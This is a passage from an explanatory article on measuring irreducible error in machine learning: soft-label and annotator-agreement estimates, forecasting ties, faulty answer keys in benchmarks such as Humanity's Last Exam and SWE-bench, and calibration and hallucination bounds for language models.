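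| Vision transformer | 0.012 | 0.117 | 9% |

In both cases, most of the total loss is excess loss. The vision transformer's loss levelled off because the model had stopped learning, though the paper gives the opposite explanation. In a separate test of five architectures on 50,000 generated images, the best one had an error rate of 1.97%, more than eight times the floor of 0.23%. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the gap to short training.

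With much more data, the floor might still make up most of the error. The ResNet's excess error fell about sixfold as its dataset grew 400-fold, and if that rate continued, the excess would equal the floor at roughly half a million images. But the paper also reports a much slower rate for a larger ResNet, at which a hundredfold increase in data would remove only about 16% of the excess. Even when the floor is known exactly, predicting when a model will reach it depends on a fitted curve.

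A more basic limitation is that these floors apply only to generated images. The generators were trained on real photographs, but their images are smoother, with only 56% to 69% as much variation in texture. A generator that blurs the details separating a dog from a wolf would make the floor too high, and one that never produces odd or badly lit animals would make it too low. Khorasani and colleagues say they are not estimating the Bayes error of nature. Their images also have no wrong labels, because each label records which generator made the image.

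A rougher version of this idea works on real text. The 2024 paper *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* uses a much larger language model as a substitute for the true probabilities. If a small model is unsure of the next word and the large one is confident, the small model's uncertainty is probably reducible. Simple classifiers that read the small model's internal activity could predict where this would happen, even on types of text they had not been trained on. The method finds excess error in the smaller model but cannot establish a floor, because any pattern the larger model has not learned will look like randomness. It also cannot be used on the most capable model available, because there is no better model to compare it with.

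### Using human disagreement

The third method needs neither a model nor the inputs. If many people label the same image and 90% of them choose "animal", we can treat 0.9 as an estimate of the true probability. A probability used in place of a single answer is called a soft label. For a task with two classes, Ishida and colleagues estimate the floor by averaging the smaller of the two probabilities over all the cases:

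$$\text{estimated floor} = \operatorname{mean}\big[\min(c,\,1-c)\big]$$

Here *c* is the soft label of a case. Suppose four images have probabilities of 1.00, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60 of showing an animal. The best answer for each is "animal", which is wrong with probability 0, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. The floor is the average of these, 13%, and most of it comes from the last image. The calculation doesn't require the images themselves. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a hospital could do it with only its doctors' decisions and stated confidence, without keeping patient data.

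If the soft labels are correct, the estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. But votes only approximate those labels, and with few voters the estimated floor is too low. With one vote per image, every soft label is 0 or 1, so the estimated floor is always zero. With two votes on an image that is truly 50:50, the voters agree half the time, so the average estimate is 25% instead of 50%.

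Ishida and colleagues could only show that this bias disappears eventually. With 10,000 images and 50 votes for each, their formula allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 0.5. Ushio and colleagues proved that the bias is always downward and that it shrinks much faster when most cases are clear. For the same 10,000 images, they calculated a bias of at most 0.0028.

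#### When a model beats the estimated floor

The images in that example come from CIFAR-10, a standard test of image recognition, and the votes come from a companion dataset called CIFAR-10H. After Ishida and colleagues sorted the images into two groups, a vision transformer made fewer mistakes than the estimated floor allowed, so something had to be wrong with the estimate or the test. Ushio and colleagues used a version of the task that separates animals from everything else, and the transformer's error rate on it was 0.05%, or about 5 images in 10,000.

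Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted the test set. They tried a version of the test without near-copies of training images, and another with entirely new images. The model's error rate rose, considerably on the new images, but stayed below the estimated floor. Bias from having too few voters could not explain the result either, because it makes the estimate too low, and this estimate was too high.

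Ishida and colleagues attribute this to the votes and the original labels coming from different processes. The makers of CIFAR-10 found full-size images by searching the web for words such as "frog", shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and then had people remove those with the wrong label. The CIFAR-10H voters saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes. They were therefore less certain, and the formula counted their uncertainty as part of the floor. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against randomly drawn votes instead of the original labels, its error was about equal to the estimated floor or slightly above it.

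But the model also saw only the shrunken images, and it recovered nearly all the original labels, so the pixels must have contained enough information to do so. The votes had measured how hard people find tiny pictures, which includes people's excess error. This is a serious problem for using the method on a superhuman model, because experts may disagree about questions that a better predictor could answer.

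The same caution applies to the other floors that Ishida and colleagues estimated. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they got 3.5%, compared with an error of 3.9% for a ResNet scored against the same kind of votes. For accept-or-reject decisions at the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2017 to 2023, they got between 6.8% and 9.6%. This calculation uses the reviewers' average scores and assumes that the final decision is random, with a probability that depends only on the score. It measures how well someone could predict the decision from the score alone. Ushio and colleagues describe it as the error rate of the most competent possible reviewer, but such a reviewer would also have read the paper.

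#### Repairing the soft labels

Calibrating the soft labels is not enough to fix this, as Ushio and colleagues show, because even a constant soft label can be calibrated. If we add four more images to the earlier example, with probabilities of 0, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, the floor is still 13%, because these mirror the first four. If we then replace all eight soft labels with their average, 0.5, they are perfectly calibrated, since half of the images can be expected to show animals, but the formula gives a floor of 50%. The floor is too high because calibration allows clear animals and clear non-animals to share a soft label of 0.5, which the formula counts as pure chance.

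Preventing this also requires soft labels that rank the cases correctly. Ushio and colleagues use isotonic calibration, which takes a distorted soft label and one ordinary label, drawn from the true probabilities, for each case. It sorts the cases by soft label, then finds the probabilities that fit the ordinary labels as closely as possible without ever decreasing along the ranking.

Suppose voters have ranked six images from least to most animal-like, and the recorded labels in that order, with 1 for an animal, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method replaces each with 0.5 and leaves the other labels unchanged. The estimated floor is (0.5 + 0.5)/6, or about 17%. The estimate would be the same even if the voters' original soft labels were far too close to 0.5, because the method uses only their order.

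Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of cases grows, as long as the distortion preserves this order. Halving the guaranteed limit on the estimate's error takes about eight times as many cases. On CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration removed the severe overestimate. They also tested several calibration methods on real datasets by adding wrong labels, which raises the floor by a predictable amount. They then checked whether the estimates rose to match. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the datasets. Sorting the soft labels into fixed groups worked well with the right number of groups, but with 25 groups on Fashion-MNIST it produced a floor above the error rate of a real classifier.

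This corrects for voters who are too cautious across the board, but not for voters who find the wrong cases difficult. If people are equally unsure about a truly ambiguous image and one that a better observer would recognise at once, the ranking puts the two together and the estimated floor is again too high. Any errors in the ordinary labels also count towards the floor. The theory so far covers only tasks with two classes.

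### What agreement between annotators can prove

Human labels that are too unreliable to give an error floor can still show that a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its test. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) does this when nobody knows the true answers, by comparing an upper limit on the people's accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

The upper limit comes from how often the annotators agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the probability that both are right. Assume that one annotator being right makes it no less likely that another is right, which is reasonable because some cases are easy for everyone. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

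$$\text{average human accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{average agreement between annotators}}$$

If annotators agree on 81% of cases, for example, their average accuracy can be at most 90%.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with the annotators' combined answer, usually a majority vote. This requires a second assumption, that when the combined answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. The rate of agreement then cannot exceed the model's accuracy, because the model agrees with a wrong combined answer no more often than it is right when the combined answer is wrong. A model whose lower limit is above the human upper limit must be more accurate than the average annotator.

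Xu and colleagues applied this to older language models. Annotators deciding whether a film review was positive or negative could have been right at most 93.9% of the time by one version of the limit and 96.0% by a more cautious one. The best model agreed with the combined answer 97.1% of the time, above both limits. A model that judged whether one sentence follows from another also exceeded the cautious limit for its task, at 91.9% against 90.4%. When the film reviews had five possible ratings, the best model agreed with the combined answer only 59.1% of the time, below the human limit of 66.0%. That doesn't show the model was worse than the annotators, because the method can only show that a model is better.

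One of the two assumptions does more harm than the other if it is false. If annotators share mistakes, they agree more often, which raises the human limit and makes it harder for a model to pass. If the model shares the annotators' mistakes, the model's lower limit is too high and it may pass when it shouldn't. A sentiment model trained on human labels could easily learn to misread a certain kind of sarcasm as people do, and the method would count those errors as correct.

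Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues tested them on two tasks with known answers, which were to find the most common colour and the most common shape in a picture. When the majority got the shape wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time. But people had labelled only 100 pictures for each task, and a model has far less opportunity to pick up human habits when it counts shapes than when it learns from thousands of human judgements.

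The certificate also shows less than its name suggests, because it compares the model with an average annotator, often an anonymous online worker, while a superhuman model has to outperform the best judges available. It doesn't give a lower limit on the floor either. If the assumptions hold, the floor for the two-way film reviews is at most 2.9%, since a real model has already done that well, but it could be as low as zero.

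### Why a tie between forecasters does not reveal the floor

Forecasting is a natural place to look for an error floor, because some of the uncertainty about future events must be irreducible given what anyone knows today. AI systems have also recently caught up with skilled people at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026, and 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance alone could easily produce a lead as small as the last one (*p* = 0.935).

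Another benchmark, ForecastBench, gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and adjusts statistically for the different questions used since then.

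It is tempting to conclude that people and machines have both run out of things to know. When two very different methods improve to the same level, that level looks like a limit. But the comparison leaves out exactly the quantity we would need. With log loss, each forecaster's expected score is the entropy of the true probabilities plus that forecaster's excess. If both answer the same questions, subtracting one score from the other removes the entropy and leaves

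$$\text{loss}_{\text{bots}} - \text{loss}_{\text{humans}} = \text{excess}_{\text{bots}} - \text{excess}_{\text{humans}}$$

A tie therefore means only that the two excesses are about equal. Suppose each event in a set has a true probability of 90%, and both teams always forecast 70%. They tie exactly, with a loss of 0.441 nats, while the floor is 0.325. This could happen if both teams read the same news and drew the same overcautious conclusion.

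None of the three methods would easily establish the error floor in forecasting. Each event happens only once, so nobody can measure its probability by repeating it. Agreement between forecasters may only reflect their shared sources, and a curve fitted to six seasons of results would be even less certain than the curves fitted for language models. The floor also changes as an event approaches and new information comes in. The Forecasting Research Institute says that parity with superforecasters does not mean its benchmark is saturated, since AI systems may go on to beat them.

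A forecaster who reliably did better than both teams would prove that neither had reached the floor. In the summer results, four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, so unless that was luck, each bot still had excess error to remove.

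## Wrong answers in the answer key

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but most other tests of language models rely on an answer key that people wrote. Even a perfect model loses marks where the key is wrong. Correcting the key would restore those marks, so the loss is not irreducible, though it can look like an error floor.

### Why the problem grows as models improve

Let *ρ* be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, and *a* the model's accuracy on the other, sound questions. Assume that the model gives the true answer wherever the key is wrong. It then disagrees with the key on all of the miskeyed questions, and on a further (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *a*) of the test because of its own mistakes. The share of disagreements caused by the key is

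$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)(1-a)}$$

With 5% of the key wrong, this gives:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score against the key | Disagreements caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 98% |

The number of wrong answers in the key is the same in every row. As the model makes fewer mistakes, errors in the key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Raising the model's true accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of its mistakes but adds less than one point to its score.

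The assumption about miskeyed questions matters a lot. If a model gives a wrong answer that differs from the key's, it still disagrees with the key, but correcting the key won't earn it a mark. If it repeats the key's mistake, it gains an undeserved mark. Suppose the 99% model repeats the mistake on half of the miskeyed questions, perhaps because it learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key. Errors in the key then cause 72% of the disagreements instead of 84%, and the model scores 96.6%, more than the 95% a perfect model would get.

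### Tests built from questions that models failed

Many test-makers keep only questions that existing models get wrong, to make the test hard. This also selects for wrong answers in the key, because they are keeping the questions where the model's answer differs from the key. The same formula therefore applies. If 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, filtering them with a model that is 90% accurate raises that share to 34%. A 99% accurate model would raise it to 84%. Both figures would be lower if the submissions were harder, because the model would fail more of the questions that have a correct key.

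*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 expert-level questions built with such a filter. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model tried got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if all but one did. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. A question with a wrong key passes this kind of filter unless a model happens to make the same mistake. If the filter let through 19% of submissions, it would make wrong keys about five times as common, so if 5% of submissions had wrong keys, 27% of the questions sent for review would have them. This is only a rough guide, since several attempts may have been versions of the same question.

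The human reviewers were poorly placed to catch these errors, because Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors were also competing for $500,000 in prizes.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that, judging by the published literature, about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. One of FutureHouse's examples asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key listed oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

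Phan and colleagues responded with audits. They estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Their reviewers worked in groups, and question writers could reply to objections. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. The 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for deciding that an answer is wrong.

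In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They judged 668 sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 revised questions had a wrong key.

The models' scores give a better estimate of the share of text-only questions that Zhai and colleagues changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on the questions whose wording or answer they changed, and by 10 points, from 33% to 43%, on the whole text-only test. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the test. The scores of four of the other six models imply the same figure.

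By this estimate, about a third of the answers originally marked wrong for GPT-5.2 were on faulty questions. But correcting those questions removed only 15% of its errors, because it got nearly half of the corrected questions wrong. On questions this hard, models from early 2026 often did not give the true answer when the key was wrong.

The reported gains may also be slightly too large. Experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could bias the new key towards the models' answers. Some corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it piece by piece. The task was to give the acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because different calculations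 on a graphics chip give slightly different results. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer testing real hardware might prefer the original.

### Answer keys that are too strict or too lenient

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of hidden tests that run the model's code. These tests can reject correct code and accept incorrect code.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. Before its release, three engineers checked each task to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). The audit covered only tasks that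 o3 often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole set.

The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the task description. A programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail for giving the function a different name.

OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Engineers working separately, with five reviewers per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

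The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It could not have exceeded about 70% if every broken task rejected correct work.

Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which explains part of the score. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review in 4.1%. But a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would still reach only 75% by the engineers' count, or 77% by the agents'. To reach 80.3%, it would have to pass at least 36 more broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents'.

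Models can pass such tasks in several ways. An overly strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all, so a model may choose an accepted one by chance or infer it from the rest of the project. It may also have seen the solution in training. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found some memorisation of this kind in SWE-Bench Pro, but much less.

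A simple formula covers both kinds of fault. If a model really solves a share *a* of the tasks, the tests reject a share *s* of correct solutions, and they accept a share *w* of incorrect ones, then

$$\text{score} = a(1-s) + (1-a)w$$

Suppose *s* is 20% and *w* is 30%. A model that solves 60% of the tasks scores 48% + 12% = 60%, so the two faults cancel and the score looks accurate. A model that solves every task scores only 80%, so the test shows a 40-point improvement as 20 points. A faulty key can therefore overstate how well weak models perform and understate how well strong ones do.

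### Mistakes that remain after cleaning

When scores level off just below 100%, the answer key may not be to blame for all the remaining errors. In Vals AI's *MATH 500* ranking for January 2026, models from three companies scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0% on 500 mathematics problems, so each is one question behind the next. All three may have run into the same wrong answers in the key, or the same questions may have been difficult for all of them. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

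In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked fifteen older benchmarks for errors. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. For one set of questions about pictures, they relabelled everything. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answers, aiming for "platinum" versions on which a reliable model could score 100%.

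One of the fifteen was GSM8K, a collection of primary-school arithmetic problems that many developers had stopped using because models scored around 95%. The paper's text gives the share of faulty questions as 5%, but its table lists 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer in a sample of 300, which is 9%. Models can still score 95% or more because they sometimes give the intended answer to a faulty question, such as one that starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty.

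The average number of errors per model on the GSM8K sample fell from 10.1 to 5.2 after the cleaning. The 27 faulty questions accounted for only about half of the average model's errors. The rest were real mistakes, which some developers had wrongly dismissed as noise.

Faulty questions caused about 90% of the errors on the simplest arithmetic benchmarks, but only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions and 10% on a set about what pronouns refer to. In one of the pronoun questions, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models said that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems where the answer was a prime number.

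Even the best model in the study, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, made two real mistakes on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions and five on 195 pronoun questions. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the results show that faulty questions can obscure real mistakes on easy questions.

### When the model corrects the people who wrote the key

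As models improve, their disagreements with the answer key become a good way to find errors in it. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's answers led experts to find mistakes in their own solutions. A weaker model would have been much less useful for this. Astra made one real mistake, so if three of the fifty original solutions had been wrong, three of its four disagreements would have pointed to an error in the key. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 54% on the same problems, would have had at least 23 disagreements, at most three of them due to the experts' mistakes.

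Models are also finding mistakes in published mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking AI to check a few dozen papers. It reported mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand. One was in a proof from Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. This is an excellent record for the reported mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the AI missed others.

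A much larger check involved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a version in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the team found a problem in a published argument for one part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and used a different route. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) points out that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, so a test that marked only the final result would not have exposed the error.

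All these corrections depend on somebody noticing a disagreement or a gap. If the model makes the same mistake as the key, an audit of the answers marked wrong will miss it. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and call their count of faulty questions a lower bound.

The effect can be large for a very accurate model. Suppose again that 5% of the key is wrong and the model is 99% accurate on the correctly keyed questions. On the miskeyed questions, it gives the true answer 80% of the time and repeats the key's mistake the other 20%. Auditors check every question on which the model and the key disagree, and they correct every key error among them. The model then appears to err on 0.95% of questions, but its true error rate is 1.95%. The audit makes the key much more accurate but misses more than half of the model's mistakes. Auditing a random sample that includes questions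 on which the model and the key agree would reveal some of them.

### Who decides when the model is the best checker

Someone still has to settle each disagreement. In the physics test, the experts could settle them, which works as long as checking an answer takes less skill than finding it.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can often replace the expert. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still check that the statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run further tests when AI wrote the code. It also gives an example of what can go wrong without a checker. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

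Many other subjects have no such checker, and experts cannot always decide whether an answer is right. When Zhai and colleagues examined the questions that had failed their first check, they could judge more than 96% of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. They treated agreement among models only as a clue, which seems right because models can share a mistake.

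An easier policy would be to count the model as right whenever it disagrees with the key. For the 99% accurate model in the table, this would be correct in 84% of disagreements. But it would also mark all of the model's mistakes as correct, so its measured error rate would be zero whatever its true error rate.

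## Whether capable models know how often they are wrong

If nobody can reliably mark a model's answers, an overseer can instead ask the model how likely each answer is to be right. If these probabilities were accurate, the overseer could expect about 100 mistakes in 10,000 answers given at 99% confidence, without having found any of them.

To estimate the probability that a model's answer is correct, researchers can ask the model for a percentage, read the probability it assigned to the answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Any of these estimates can be badly wrong, so researchers have to test them on questions with known answers.

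### Measuring calibration

Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and work out what share of each group is right. A reliability diagram plots this share against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line, and an overconfident one gives a line below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group:

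$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* of the *n* answers fall in group *m*.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

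where *a* is the overall accuracy. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. It is high when the model's confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

For the 80/20 task, the split looks like this (with rounded figures):

| Predictor | Error rate | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
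|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Always 93.2% confident | 6.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Always 99% confident | 6.8% | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Coin flip, always 50% confident | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The coin flip is perfectly calibrated but has 43.2 points of excess error, so good calibration cannot show that a model has reached its error floor. The uncertainty term doesn't reveal the floor either. In weather forecasting, that term depends on how often it rains, which the forecaster cannot change. Here the outcome is whether the model was right, so the term changes with the model's accuracy.

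A real model came close to the second row in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of training models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. One method gave a 30-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.023, nearly the best in the study. But the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Its Brier score was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.142 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy, 82.8%, every time. Another method produced almost the same ECE, 0.022, but the model trained with it gave the right answer higher confidence 79.7% of the time.

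### Why text prediction leads to made-up facts

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that matches its training text well must produce some plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, even if everything in that text is true.

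For example, suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next sample will be something new as the share of samples seen exactly once. So about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen, and nothing else in the text reveals these dates. A model that imitates the text will still usually give a date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, for an overall error rate of about 19.9%.

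The model isn't necessarily wrong about the 20 million people who appear once in its training data. Their number only helps estimate how many people don't appear in it at all.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". If *s* is the share of the training examples that are the only one about their subject, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question and *N* is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

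$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's output departs from the training text. If it is zero, the birthday example gives a lower bound of 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18.0%. With only a million examples, the third term is 11.8 points and the bound falls to 7.7%. The bound is usually summarized as saying that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, but this is accurate only with a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method with a δ of zero would err on at most 20.1% of questions in the larger example, so the bound is close to the best possible.

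Their more general result links making statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen false ones. We can use the model as a judge by accepting a statement if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. If |*V*| is the number of valid statements, then

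$$\text{error rate when generating} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when judging} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake a judge can make:

- If the judge accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. But the model produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice as much.
- If the judge rejects true statements, each one counts for half its share of real text, because true statements are half of the test. If δ is zero, the model must produce low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text. Very few of those it produces can be true, because each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Nearly all the rest are false.

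In the birthday example, the judge rejects the true statements about unfamiliar people because it cannot tell them from false ones. These statements make up 20% of the true half, so the judge errs on 10% of the test. Doubling this gives 20% again.

### What the bound assumes and how to escape it

The proofs assume that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text and that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing one person's birthday does not help predict another's. They also assume that the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when it contains some.

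The bound places little limit on how accurate models can be about facts that appear repeatedly in the training text. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong. But they have often invented academic references, even though most real papers appear in several places, such as journal sites and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, so their theory doesn't explain this well-known kind of hallucination. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

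A model can also avoid the bound by declining to answer. If it outputs "I don't know" for every question about an unfamiliar person, it moves 20% of its probability onto one phrase. That raises δ to about 0.2, and the lower bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, outputs "I don't know" for everything else, and never hallucinates.

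The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread because the paper's measure of calibration, δ, compares the model's output with its training text. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a model that declines unfamiliar questions can be perfectly calibrated in that sense.

These errors come from missing knowledge, not randomness. A person's birthday is fixed, and anyone with the birth certificate can get it right every time, so Kalai and colleagues call the uncertainty epistemic. More text from the same source would reduce it slowly, while checking a register would remove it for that person, much as a single label from the right place reveals Young's hidden bit. The 18–20% floor in the example applies only to a base model that has to answer from this training text.

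### What changes as models grow

More data would help only slowly because new text keeps introducing new rare facts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) calculate the rate for a simplified case in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*k*<sup>α</sup>, the share of items seen exactly once in *m* samples falls in proportion to *m*<sup>1/α − 1</sup>. They measured α at 1.114 for the words in a collection of stories, so doubling the data would reduce the once-seen share by about 7%.

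They then tested whether a related kind of miscalibration shrinks as models grow. A model is entropy calibrated if the average uncertainty in the text it writes equals its log loss on text written by people. In practice, base models become more uncertain as they write, because they continue from their own slightly odd output. Cao and colleagues measured this gap in four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a power law to each:

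| Text | Exponent predicted from word frequencies | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Competition code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.13, reducing the gap tenfold would take a model about 50 million times larger. For code, where the exponent is −0.35, it would take a model about 700 times larger. Three datasets are too few to establish the link with word frequencies, but the larger models were clearly not much better than the smaller ones on ordinary prose.

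This result concerns long passages of text. Models are much better calibrated on short answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. When answering in a word or a sentence, nearly all the base models they tested, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

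Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the way base models learn. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence would reduce its log loss, and training would probably make such a simple improvement. The model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

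Among these base models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so good calibration is no sign that a model is particularly capable. A very small model can be about as well calibrated as a large one while getting far more questions wrong, which makes it a real example of the coin flip in the 80/20 task.

### How later training changes confidence

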